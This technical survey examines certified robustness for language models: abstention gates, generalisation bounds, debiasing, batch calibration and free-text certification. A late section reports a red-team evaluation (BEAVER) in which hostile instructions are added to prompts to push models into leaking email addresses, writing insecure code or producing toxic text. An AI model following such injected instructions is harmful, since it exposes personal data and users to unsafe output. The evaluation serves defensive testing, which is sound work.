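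Andrew ran both models again with an abstention gate, a rule that withholds the answer when the evidence seems too weak. The gated Mistral model abstained on 16 of the 20 notes before any edits, and none of the other four was certified. If both runs used the same notes, the gate eliminated all five certificates. Losing certificates can be worthwhile if the gate mostly withholds wrong answers, but there is little sign that this one did. In a larger test on 60 notes, Mistral was right on 61.7% without the gate and on 55.6% of the 27 notes it still answered with the gate, a difference well within chance.

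The gated BERT model abstained on 28 of its 30 notes. In a separate test on 150 notes, it answered only six, all correctly, so its accuracy was 100% on the notes it answered and 4% on all 150. The ungated version got 74% right. Andrew attributes the abstentions to faulty training labels, but they still show why a paper that excludes abstentions from its accuracy needs to report how many there were.

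Abstentions can also make a model look unstable. Andrew inserted contradictions into notes and counted an answer as stable only if the model gave the same answer, not an abstention, for both the original and the altered note. Mistral's stability was 88.3% without the gate and 30.0% with it. The gated model abstained on 43.3% of the altered notes, and each abstention counted as unstable, even though declining to answer a contradictory note is arguably the right response.

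### From the tested prompts to new ones

A certified fraction describes the prompts in the test set. Someone deploying a model wants to know about prompts it hasn't seen yet. Remark F.4 of Zhou and colleagues makes this step for their probabilistic certificate, on the assumption that the tested prompts are independent draws from the same source as the new ones:

1. Let q be the share of all prompts from that source that would be certified. In a sample of m prompts, s are.
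2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that s/m differs from q by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a chosen error level ψ gives t = √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)).
3. With confidence 1 − ψ, q is therefore at least s/m − t.
4. On a certified prompt, the model is right on at least a share 1 − φ of random perturbations. Giving it no credit for any other prompt, the probability of a correct answer on a random perturbation of a new prompt is at least

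(1 − φ) · max(0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))).

With m = 70, ψ = 0.05 and φ = 0.1, the square root is 0.162, so the formula subtracts 16.2 percentage points from the certified fraction and then multiplies the result by 0.9. Even if all 70 prompts were certified, the guarantee would be only 75.4%. The highest certified fraction Zhou and colleagues report is 66 of 70 prompts (94.3%), after they corrected the model's scores for bias. The guarantee is then 70.2%. With 11 certified prompts (15.7%), it is zero. For the uncorrected models, the guarantee is zero in 24 of the 35 combinations of model, task and type of perturbation.

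According to the paper's appendix, these guarantees come from the 30 held-out prompts of each task, but the printed numbers don't match that. With 30 prompts, the formula subtracts 24.8 points, so the guarantee can't exceed 67.7%, yet the paper prints 69.0% and 70.2%. If we instead put the certified fractions of the 70 test prompts into the formula, we get every printed guarantee to within rounding. The balanced accuracies printed beside them may come from the held-out prompts. Using the 70 test prompts makes the guarantees larger than 30 prompts would allow, but they are still valid because the test prompts are also separate from the training prompts.

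Two other problems matter more. First, the formula treats every certificate as true, but the certificates rely on intervals estimated from about 35 copies. If each prompt that doesn't meet the guarantee had a 5% chance of being certified anyway, we would have to subtract another five points before multiplying, which would lower 70.2% to 65.7%. Second, in the tests with format changes, all the prompts of a task share the same few dozen formats. If those formats happen to be easy, the certificates all err in the same direction, and adding more prompts doesn't correct the error.

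The formula is also looser than it needs to be, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the fact that a share close to 100% varies little from sample to sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound does, and it puts q at 87.4% or more when 66 of 70 prompts are certified, which would raise the guarantee from 70.2% to 78.7%. If all 70 were certified, the guarantee would be 86.2%. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes 738 prompts to reduce the deduction to five points and more than 18,000 to reduce it to one.

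This guarantee doesn't require the per-prompt certificates. It concerns the average accuracy over new prompts and random perturbations, which we can estimate directly by computing the model's accuracy on the perturbed copies of each prompt and averaging over prompts. For the science questions, where one of the 70 prompts was certified, the formula gives a lower bound of zero. If the average accuracy was 97.5%, applying the same inequality to the 70 per-prompt accuracies gives a lower bound of 81.3%.

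The certified fraction reflects how errors are spread across prompts, which the average leaves out. A model that is right on 90% of perturbed copies may fail on one copy in ten of every prompt, or on every copy of one prompt in ten. A user who keeps rephrasing the same question would find the second kind of failure much more frustrating. But that user can't learn from either number whether a particular new prompt is one of the reliable ones.

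### Why published fractions are hard to compare

LipsLev does better on longer texts, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested every one-character edit, which suggests that it isn't just a product of the proof method. On AG News, the texts whose predictions no edit changed averaged 248 characters, and the others averaged 221. On SST-2, the averages were 110 and 93. With the same kind of model, a dataset of long emails will therefore probably produce more certificates than a dataset of short questions.

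The unit of "one edit" also differs between papers. It is a character in LipsLev, a word in RanMASK, and a token in Huang and colleagues' work. Huang and colleagues also allow the certificate to cover only some operations, such as deletions alone, which can give a larger radius for the same vote.

Even two sets of one-character changes can differ greatly in size. An interval method from 2019 allowed only swaps between neighbouring keys, which gives at most 722 versions of an AG News text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow any character to be inserted, deleted or replaced, which gives up to 85,686. Certifying 60% of texts is therefore a much weaker result for the first set than for the second.

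The certified fraction also depends on which tasks are counted. Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the model's clean balanced accuracy was at least 70% and perturbations lowered it by more than one point. The first condition probably raises the certified fraction and the second lowers it. For Llama 3.1 8B with format changes, they list 24 tasks, and the new formats improved accuracy on eight of them. Six tasks met both conditions. The model's average certified fraction of 7.9% therefore describes tasks selected partly because format changes lower accuracy on them. The fraction varied widely across the six tasks, from zero on three of them to 18.6% on another.

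Only some certificates require the answer to be correct. In the invented dataset, this requirement changed the result by only four points, because few answers were wrong. It could matter much more for Mistral's clinical notes, where more than a third of the answers in the larger test were wrong. Andrew's five certificates guarantee that the answers are stable, but some of those answers may be wrong.

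The table puts some published figures beside their conditions. It leaves out CluCERT, whose radii are not valid for the original prompts.

| Method | Texts | Allowed changes | What the certificate covers | Must the answer be right? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER with BERT | IMDB, a few hundred words | Every word, listed synonyms only | All changes, for a vote | Yes | 87.35% certified |
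| RanMASK (rerun, 80% masked) | AG News, 38 words | Any replacement words | All changes, for a vote | Matters little, 94% are right | Median radius 2 words |
| CERT-ED (90% deleted) | Spam emails, 228 words | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | All changes, for a vote | Matters little, 98% are right | Median radius 6 words |
| Purification with GPT-4o | Harmful requests only | Tokens replaced | All changes, for a vote | Yes, it must flag the request | Average radius 2.02 tokens |
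| LipsLev | AG News, about 240 characters | One character inserted, deleted or replaced | All changes, for the model itself | Yes | 38.80% certified |
| Margin test, Llama 3.1 8B | Six filtered tasks | Random formats | 90% of random changes, for the model itself | Yes | 7.9% certified |
| Margin test, Llama 3.1 8B | Six filtered tasks | Random typos, invisible characters and markup | 90% of random changes, for the model itself | Yes | 20.7% certified |
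| Counting, Mistral Small 3.2 | Clinical notes, typically 33 words | One or two random edits | 95% of random changes, for the model itself | No | 5 of 20 certified |

The margin test provides one of the weakest guarantees in the table and still has the lowest certified fractions, while SAFER allows every word to change and has the highest. Much of this difference comes from the test conditions. SAFER's synonym lists exclude most changes, and the margin test uses conservative inequalities on tasks where perturbations are known to hurt performance. The fractions therefore don't show that film reviews are safe from attackers, or that Llama fails on 92% of prompts in a new format.

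Results can be compared when only one condition differs, as when LipsLev and interval bounds certify the same classifier against the same edits. Such comparisons would be possible far more often if papers published the radius for every prompt, along with whether the answer was correct and whether there was an abstention. Readers could then compute all the measures in this section, as we did for the 100 invented prompts. An average radius of 1.20 isn't enough to compute any of the others.

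## How debiasing changes the certified fraction

If perturbations shift a model's scores in a predictable direction, we can estimate the shift and subtract it. Zhou and colleagues call this debiasing. Their simplest version subtracts a constant from a logit, and a more flexible version predicts a different shift for each prompt.

### Subtracting a constant

Suppose a classifier answers "1" when its score is above zero and "2" when it is below. It gives one clean prompt a score of 1 and another a score of −1, and answers both correctly. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four effects of perturbations on the average scores, illustrated here with invented numbers.

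| Case | Average score, right answer "1" | Average score, right answer "2" | Does a constant help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | −0.2 | No, any constant moves one of them closer to the wrong side |
| b | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes, subtract 1.5 |
| c | −0.5 | −2.5 | Yes, add 1.5 |
| d | 2 | −2 | No need, the perturbations already help |

The constant is also subtracted on clean prompts, because the correction is applied without knowing which prompts someone has perturbed. In case b, subtracting 1.5 restores the perturbed scores to 1 and −1, but it turns the clean score of 1 into −0.5, which gives the wrong answer. Subtracting only 0.75 gets all four answers right, with smaller margins.

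Zhou and colleagues tried constants on two-label tasks, looking for values that ranked near the top on the training prompts for both accuracy and logit stability. They found such a value in only seven of 23 combinations of model, task and perturbation type. In six of the seven, accuracy on perturbed prompts rose by between 0.5 and 12.8 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on the parrot-story task with new formats, it rose by 11.1 points, but accuracy on clean prompts fell by 10.1 points.

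### Predicting the shift for each prompt

The flexible version uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the training prompts and their perturbed copies, and record the feature vector x that reaches the last layer for each copy.
2. For each answer logit, compute the shift, meaning the copy's logit minus the clean prompt's logit.
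3. Fit weights vᵢ that predict the shift in logit i from the copy's features.
4. Add a constant βᵢ, halfway between the largest and smallest errors that remain.
5. Subtract the predicted shift from the logit.

The last layer computes ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ, so subtracting ⟨vᵢ, x⟩ + βᵢ only replaces wᵢ with wᵢ − vᵢ and bᵢ with bᵢ − βᵢ. The corrected model is the same size as the original and takes no longer to run.

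Leaving aside βᵢ, predicting the shift is equivalent to predicting the clean logit from the perturbed features, because a copy's logit minus its shift is the clean logit. The new last layer is therefore trained to reproduce the model's own clean logits, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights, so the method needs no correct labels. If the model gets a clean prompt wrong, the training teaches it to give the same wrong answer on the perturbed copies.

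The choice of βᵢ is questionable. The regression already makes the errors average out to roughly zero, so a nonzero βᵢ reintroduces an average shift to reduce the largest error. If the errors lie between −0.2 and 0.2 except for one of 3, βᵢ is 1.4, and every prompt's logit moves by that amount because of one unusual copy.

Zhou and colleagues report the effect of this version on all 24 of Llama's tasks with format changes. Debiasing raised accuracy on 12 of the 16 tasks where the new formats had lowered it, but lowered accuracy on five of the eight where they had raised it, as in case d. The worst result was on a task where the new formats lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and debiasing lowered it by another 24.6.

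### The certified fractions

The main experiments used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on classification tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. For each task, Zhou and colleagues took 200 prompts and made 200 perturbed versions of each. They used 100 prompts to fit the correction, 70 to test it and 30 for the guarantees about new prompts. The test formats differed from the training formats.

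The selection rule described earlier, which requires high clean accuracy and a visible drop under perturbation, left 19 pairs of model and task for format changes and 16 for text changes. Three of the 35 pairs don't meet the rule on the test prompts. Two are Olmo on a word-counting task, counted once for each type of change, where its clean balanced accuracy works out at about 49%. The third is Qwen on the science questions, where text changes slightly improved its accuracy.

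The table gives the average certified fraction, in percent, before and after debiasing for a failure allowance of 0.1. The brackets contain 95% intervals from resampling the tasks.

| Changes | Model (tasks) | Chebyshev, before | Chebyshev, after | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama (6) | 7.9 (2.1–14.3) | 17.4 (4.0–37.1) | 0 | 6.9 (0–17.4) |
| Format | Olmo (8) | 8.9 (1.1–21.2) | 36.4 (14.6–58.8) | 3.9 (0–18.8) | 17.0 (5.7–30.0) |
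| Format | Qwen (5) | 9.4 (2.3–21.7) | 55.7 (21.1–78.3) | 0 | 27.4 (8.3–56.9) |
| Text | Llama (6) | 20.7 (7.9–35.5) | 29.5 (12.9–52.1) | 4.8 (1.0–13.1) | 6.2 (1.7–12.6) |
| Text | Olmo (7) | 8.8 (0.8–20.4) | 13.5 (5.1–26.3) | 2.7 (0.2–6.3) | 1.6 (0–4.3) |
| Text | Qwen (3) | 32.4 (1.4–48.6) | 63.8 (22.9–87.1) | 12.4 (0–19.5) | 31.0 (13.8–61.4) |

The intervals are wide because each rests on three to eight tasks. Most of them overlap, but the figures before and after debiasing come from the same prompts, so the right comparison is task by task. The Chebyshev fraction rose in 26 of the 35 pairs, fell in five and stayed at zero in four. Format changes account for 15 of the rises and two of the falls.

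The median change over the 35 pairs is 8.6 points, or six prompts out of 70, which is much less than the mean of 19.7 points. Two tasks account for about 70% of Olmo's gain with format changes. Llama's gain comes entirely from two tasks, and on the other four its certified fraction fell by an average of 3.9 points.

The Hoeffding figures are lower but easier to trust, because a single wrong answer among the sampled copies rules out a certificate. The Hoeffding fraction rose in 15 pairs, fell in 4 and didn't change in 16. So debiasing seems to produce more reliable prompts, at least for Qwen, but the evidence is weak for Llama and Olmo with text changes.

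### Why accuracy and certification can move apart

On some tasks debiasing greatly improved accuracy but hardly changed the certified fraction, or lowered it. This can happen because the test depends on the average margin over the perturbed copies. The condition ρ ≥ −μ + ξ is the same as ρ + μ ≥ ξ, and ρ + μ is that average. With Chebyshev's inequality and φ = 0.1, it has to be at least 3.16 standard deviations above zero. The model can be right on most copies of a prompt with an average far below that.

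Take a two-label task in which every clean prompt has a margin of 1.5 and the margins of perturbed copies have a standard deviation of 1. Perturbations push all the scores towards label "2" by 2.5. If the margins follow a bell curve and half the prompts belong to each label, debiasing with the right constant has this effect:

| | Average margin, label "1" | Average margin, label "2" | Accuracy | Certified |
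|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| After | 1.5 | 1.5 | 93% | 0% |

Before debiasing, the bias gave the prompts with label "2" margins so large that all of them were certified. Removing the bias evened out the margins, and no prompt had a large enough margin to be certified.

Something similar may have happened when Llama chose the right ending for a story (task 296) in new formats. Debiasing raised its accuracy on perturbed prompts from about 62% to 87%, while the certified fraction fell from 18.6% (13 prompts) to 2.9% (two prompts). Checking this explanation would require the labels of the 13 prompts, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. A model that always answers "2" would be certified on half the prompts of a balanced task, so papers should report the certified fraction separately for each label.

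The science questions (task 1297) are a more extreme case. With new formats, Olmo's accuracy rose from about 55% to 96% and Qwen's from about 62% to 98%, yet none of Olmo's 70 prompts and only two of Qwen's were certified. All four pairs whose certified fraction stayed at zero involve this task. Its questions have eight options, and splitting the failure allowance equally among the seven wrong options raises the required average lead from 3.16 to 8.4 standard deviations. If Olmo's plain accuracy was close to its balanced accuracy, more than half of its prompts must have been within the permitted 10% failure rate.

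Qwen showed the opposite pattern on task 220, which involves choosing a title for a short story. Its accuracy in new formats rose only from about 92% to 98%, but the certified fraction rose from zero to 94.3%. Most answers were already right before debiasing, so the spread of the margins was probably what prevented certification. The regression can reduce that spread because it predicts a different shift for each copy, whereas a constant shifts every copy equally. The best constant Zhou and colleagues found for this task lowered accuracy on perturbed prompts by 1.1 points. "Debiasing" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the regression, which removes some of the random variation as well as the average shift.

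Llama's certified fraction also rose without much gain in accuracy. On stereotype classification (task 280) in new formats, the fraction rose from zero to 37.1%, although accuracy on perturbed prompts fell by 3.9 points. On general science questions (task 286), it rose from 15.7% to 51.4%, while accuracy rose by 0.3 points. This makes sense for a method that trains the model to give the same answer on perturbed copies as on the clean prompt. More prompts become always right, but others become always wrong, and average accuracy barely changes. This may still be an improvement for someone who wants consistent behaviour.

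Zhou and colleagues also report large reductions in their robustness radius, the limit on how far perturbations move a logit, but this measure is a poor guide here. It shrank by 94.6% on the stereotype task even though accuracy fell. The formula gives the standard deviation far more weight than the bias, so a last layer that ignored the prompt and always produced the same logits could score very well.

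### Do the certified prompts hold up?

The certificates mostly held on perturbed copies that Zhou and colleagues had set aside. After debiasing, balanced accuracy on these copies of Chebyshev-certified prompts was at least 96.6% for every pair except Olmo on the parrot-story task in new formats, where it was 91.9%. Only five prompts were certified for that pair, so one or more of them may well have fallen below the guaranteed 90%. For Hoeffding-certified prompts, balanced accuracy was 100% for every pair.

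Accuracy on the uncertified prompts ranged from 31.9% to 97.8%. On Llama's stereotype task, it fell from 69.7% before debiasing to 34.3% after. Part of that drop occurred because the 26 prompts that became certified left the uncertified group, and they were presumably among its most accurate.

### The cost on clean prompts

The table averages the task-level changes in balanced accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of incoming prompts that must be perturbed for debiasing's gains to equal its losses. For example, if debiasing gains 13.9 points on perturbed prompts and loses 4.4 on clean ones, the gains outweigh the losses when more than 4.4/(13.9 + 4.4), or 24%, of prompts are perturbed.

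| Changes | Model | Lost to perturbations | Regained by debiasing | Change on clean prompts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 22.9 | 13.9 | −4.4 | 24% |
| Format | Olmo | 15.4 | 10.6 | −3.3 | 24% |
| Format | Qwen | 17.0 | 16.1 | −2.7 | 14% |
| Text | Llama | 17.7 | 11.1 | −13.4 | 55% |
| Text | Olmo | 23.0 | 11.2 | −11.4 | 50% |
| Text | Qwen | 2.4 | 2.3 | −1.0 | 30% |

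Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean prompts as modest, which is fair for format changes. For typos and invisible characters, however, Llama and Olmo lost about as much accuracy on clean prompts as they gained on perturbed ones. Debiasing these two models would make a system less accurate overall unless at least half of its users send text as messy as the perturbed prompts. The worst result was for Llama on the science questions with text changes, where clean accuracy fell by 36.3 points and perturbed accuracy rose by 2.3.

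The paper nevertheless reports a combined improvement of 2.4% for that case. This is possible only if the combined score includes many perturbed copies of each clean prompt. If the clean and perturbed results had equal weight, the combined score would fall by about 22%.

To control the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the regression, equal to α times the squared size of the corrections that the new layer makes on clean prompts. A positive α pushes these corrections toward zero. Under the earlier interpretation, the penalty adds the clean prompts to the training data, each with weight α.

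The tested values of α range from −0.1 to 0.1, which is probably too narrow a range to learn much. For format changes, the training data contain 100 perturbed copies of every prompt. If each clean prompt enters once, α = 0.1 gives it a thousandth of the combined weight of its copies, and equal weight would require α = 100. In the four tasks reported, all apparently on Qwen, raising α from 0 to 0.1 changed clean accuracy by no more than about one prompt out of 30 and left the Chebyshev fractions unchanged.

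Negative values of α are harder to justify, because they reward the new layer for changing its answers on clean prompts. On the parrot-story task, α = −0.1 still raised the certified fraction from 41.4% to 61.4% and removed the drop in accuracy on clean prompts. But on the story-ending task, clean accuracy rose by 10 points at α = −0.05 and fell by 33.3 points at α = −0.01. Anyone using a negative α would therefore need to check it on fresh prompts.

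### Batch calibration

An older method corrects the scores without any clean prompts to compare against. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, work from a different group, run the model on a batch of unlabelled prompts that share a format, average the log-probability of each label over the batch, and subtract that average from each prompt's score for the label:

corrected score of label j = log p(j | x) − γ · (average of log p(j | x) over the batch).

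The standard version sets γ to 1. With some labelled examples, one can instead choose the γ that gives the best accuracy.

Suppose that in a batch of ten prompts, label "1" leads label "2" by 0.8 on average. Batch calibration subtracts 0.8 from every lead, so a prompt on which "1" leads by 0.5 gets the answer "2". The subtraction makes sense if about half the right answers are "1", because then an unbiased model would have an average lead near zero. If nine of the ten right answers are "1", a good model should have a positive average lead, and subtracting it creates errors.

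On 13 classification tasks with one worked example per label in the prompt, the method raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for Google's PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. About ten unlabelled prompts were enough for a good correction. Tuning γ on labelled examples added about one percentage point for PaLM 2-S.

Debiasing subtracts a shift measured on pairs of clean and perturbed prompts, so it doesn't depend on how common each label is. But it applies the same correction to clean prompts and to every kind of perturbation it was fitted for. Batch calibration computes a new correction for each format, which may avoid much of the harm on clean prompts, but it needs a batch of prompts in the same format with reasonably balanced labels.

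Batch calibration gives no certificates, which Zhou and colleagues count as a drawback, but if the correction is estimated once and then frozen, counting correct answers on random copies of the prompt can certify the resulting model. This works because the frozen correction is just another constant in the last layer. If the correction is re-estimated for every batch, the answer to one prompt depends on the other prompts in its batch, and a certificate would have to hold those prompts fixed.

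### How other methods compare

Zhou and colleagues didn't run batch calibration on their own tasks, so there is no direct comparison of certified fractions. The best evidence on the older methods comes from *When Punctuation Matters*, by Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), several of whom are also on the debiasing team. They tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 Natural Instructions tasks, using ten formats. Their main measure is the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. The baseline is an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

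Batch calibration worked best, raising average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reducing the spread on six. Template ensembles, which average the label probabilities over several formats, reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can spoil the average.

Batch calibration lost its advantage when Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the examples. They ranked five methods by a score that accounts for unequal classes. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2 (1 is best), while the baseline's improved from 2.9 to 2.7. Debiasing on pairs may therefore be safer for tasks with similar imbalance, such as filtering spam or detecting rare threats.

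Accuracy also varied more across formats when the model wrote out its answer than when the software picked the most probable of the allowed answers. The standard deviation was about 16 points against 1.5 for Gemma 2 9B, and 5.5 against 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Debiasing works on the logits of the allowed answers, which is the more stable setting, so its certified fractions may be too optimistic for a model that replies freely.

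Larger models were less sensitive to format. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. A majority vote over several formats reduced the spread to 1.8 and 2.8 for the first two. Unlike debiasing, the vote doesn't require access to the models' weights, only their answers, but it multiplies the compute needed for each answer.

### Fine-tuning with labels

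Someone who has correct labels can train the model itself. LoRA, a training method that takes little compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices that are added to them. Zhou and colleagues trained such matrices in one layer of Qwen on clean and perturbed prompts and found that this also improved certification. Debiasing the trained model sometimes improved it further. Unlike debiasing, training on labels can correct answers that were wrong on the clean prompt.

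Seleznyov and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about LoRA. Training on varied formats gave the highest accuracy of the methods they compared, but it significantly reduced the spread on only one of eight models and increased it on another. These findings are compatible, because if training raises accuracy by ten points in every format, the spread stays the same, but the model gets more prompts right by a comfortable margin, so more of them qualify for a certificate.

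Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether such training carries over to new tasks. They trained four models on 48 datasets with several phrasings of each instruction, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. The gap between the best and worst phrasing was still 40% to 57% of performance. Methods that penalise different outputs for different phrasings mostly did no better than training on one phrasing per batch. On the Llama models, one such penalty made outputs more consistent on the training tasks than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks.

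Debiasing hasn't been tested this way. Zhou and colleagues fit a separate correction for each task and type of perturbation, and the new formats in their tests use the same kinds of separators and numbering as the training formats. For format changes, each correction takes about 10,000 runs of the model on perturbed copies. That is little computation for a system that answers one kind of question all day, but such a correction doesn't obviously help a general chatbot.

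### Correcting a middle layer

When the answer is a piece of text instead of a label, correcting a few answer logits isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried correcting the features inside the network:

1. Choose a layer and record its feature vector at the last token of the prompt, for clean and perturbed versions of the training prompts.
2. Subtract the average difference between the two versions from the vectors, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
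3. Use a regression to predict how far a perturbation has moved the vector along that direction.
4. Correct the vector along that direction only, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The tests used Qwen with typos and other text changes, and each dataset supplied 100 prompts for training and 175 for testing. The datasets were GSM8K (mathematics problems), Natural Questions and TriviaQA (factual questions), and XSum (news articles to summarise). The table gives the points lost to these changes and the share of that loss that a correction in each layer recovered.

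| | Natural Questions | GSM8K | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 9.5 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 8.9 |
| Layer 0 | 104.5% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 123.1% |
| Layer 8 | 105.5% | 68.8% | 83.4% | 111.8% |
| Layer 16 | 79.6% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 56.0% |
| Layer 32 | −31.4% | −79.5% | −33.7% | −125.9% |

Correcting an early layer recovered most of the loss, even though the correction changes only a single direction. A figure above 100% means the corrected model did better on perturbed prompts than the original did on clean ones. The mathematics problems remained the hardest, and even the best correction left about 11 of the 34.3 lost points unrecovered. Correcting layer 32 did harm, and on XSum it more than doubled the loss. A possible explanation is that later layers can use the features repaired by an early correction, while a late correction may disrupt a prediction that is nearly final. The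 experiments don't test this explanation. Zhou and colleagues also give no clean-prompt scores after the correction, so whether it hurts performance on clean prompts is unknown.

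## Certificates when the answer is free text

Correcting a middle layer improved the scores of generated answers, but that doesn't certify them. To certify an answer, someone first has to decide what counts as the same answer, which is much harder for a paragraph than for a label. A model asked why the sky is blue may write that air scatters sunlight, or that blue light bounces around in the atmosphere. Under a proof about the exact text, these would count as different answers.

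Seferis and colleagues point out that a vote over altered copies of the prompt may produce no majority if every possible text is its own class. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁵⁰ classes for replies of 32 tokens, so the model could easily give a different reply to each copy.

Chatbots also usually choose tokens at random, so the answer may change even if the prompt stays the same. A checkable claim therefore has to be about a probability or the result of a vote, and there are three main ways to get such a claim.

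### Sorting replies into classes

Seferis and colleagues use a second model as a judge to sort the replies into a few classes. For a safety filter, the classes are harmful and harmless. For a robot, they are the commands it can carry out, such as opening its gripper. For general questions, the judge compares each new reply with the earlier ones. It adds a vote to an earlier reply if the two mean the same, and otherwise starts a new class.

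The model and the judge together form a classifier, so the voting proof applies to their combined output. One weakness of the version for general questions is that it uses the same batch of replies to create the classes and to supply the votes. It would be safer to use two separate batches, as the voting procedure for labels does, by choosing a reference reply from the first and then asking the judge which replies in the second match it.

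The judge can also be wrong. Let p be the share of replies that are truly harmless, and suppose the judge errs with probability ε on harmful and harmless replies alike. The share it labels harmless is then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

which gives p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If the lower bound on q is 0.80 and ε is 0.05, then p is at least 0.83. Correcting for the errors raises the bound, because a judge that errs equally in both directions pulls every share towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that if q's lower bound exceeds one half, it is also a valid lower bound for p, even when nobody knows ε, as long as ε is below one half.

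That conclusion depends on the judge having the same error rate on harmful and harmless replies. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful replies but never flags a harmless one. If 60% of the replies are harmful, it labels 52% of all replies harmless, and the majority verdict is wrong. The formula also needs the exact error rate. If 5% is only an upper limit and the true rate is 1%, p may be as low as 0.81.

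Even with a perfect judge, a certificate that most replies stay harmless allows nearly half of them to be harmful, so it guarantees little about any single reply. The smoothed system also outputs only a class, so its operator still has to choose a reply to show the user.

Seferis and colleagues tested the safety version on LLaVA 1.6, a model that reads text and images. They paired harmful requests with a picture, added Gaussian noise to the picture and left the text alone. Gemma 2 9B was the judge. Their theory predicts that using n copies shrinks the average certified radius by a fraction of about 1.64z/√n, where z depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 at the 99.9% they used. The experimental results roughly matched this prediction. With 100 copies, the radius was about 60% of its size with 1,000 copies and half its size with 10,000. This reduction is substantial, although the abstract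 describes the loss from using so few copies as minimal. Certified accuracy fell less and was about 15% lower with 100 copies than with 10,000. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

They leave noisy text prompts for future work because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. A slightly grainy photograph still shows the same scene, but a prompt with random words replaced may become a different question. Masking and deletion give valid bounds for a model combined with a judge, but a model given only a tenth of a question will rarely write a useful answer.

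### Searching the tree of likely replies

The second approach keeps the prompt fixed and bounds the probability that the reply satisfies a rule. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this without sampling. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER builds a tree of partial replies and repeats two steps:

1. Take the most probable branch that is still unresolved.
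2. If the reply on it is complete, check it against the rule. If not, run the model once and add a branch for each possible next token.

The total probability of the complete replies known to satisfy the rule is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it. Subtracting the total probability of the replies known to break the rule from 1 gives an upper bound.

Suppose someone asks for Ana's contact details, and the rule forbids giving an email address. To keep the tree small, we treat the address as one token.

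| Step | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the empty reply | "Sorry" 0.60, the address 0.30, "Call" 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it on "Sorry" | The reply ends there 0.54, continues 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Check the complete reply "Sorry" | Satisfies the rule | 0.54 | 1 |
| Run it on the address | The reply ends there 0.24, continues 0.06 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Check the complete reply with the address | Breaks the rule | 0.54 | 0.76 |

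Three unresolved branches remain, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.06. Their sum, 0.22, is the gap between the bounds. For some rules, BEAVER can stop exploring a branch earlier. Once a reply contains the address, no continuation can remove it, so the whole probability of 0.30 counts as breaking the rule and the upper bound falls to 0.70.

The search ends when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model than taking the most probable branch first. A longer reply can't be more probable than its own beginning, so this order never runs the model on a branch below the tolerance.

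A small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small gap between the lower and upper bounds, because the probabilities of thousands of unlikely branches can add up. On one task with Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER resolved every branch with a probability above 0.001, but its bounds still averaged 0.4% and 39.4%.

### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, with hostile instructions added to the requests. The rules forbade leaking real Enron email addresses, writing insecure code, and writing text that a toxicity classifier flags. They call a prompt risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of giving a reply that breaks the rule, and safe otherwise. They classify a prompt as open when the bounds can't show whether it is risky or safe. The table gives the number of prompts in each group, from a 2026 revision of the paper.

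| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But that method is a weak baseline. It draws random replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds are certain, but drawing the same reply again doesn't tighten them.

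A tester who can accept 95% confidence would do much better by sampling replies and counting violations. If the tester plans to draw two replies and both break the rule, that is enough to call the prompt risky. This takes at most 64 runs of the model, because replies were limited to 32 tokens, while BEAVER needed an average of 511 for Llama on toxicity. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds have no sampling error.

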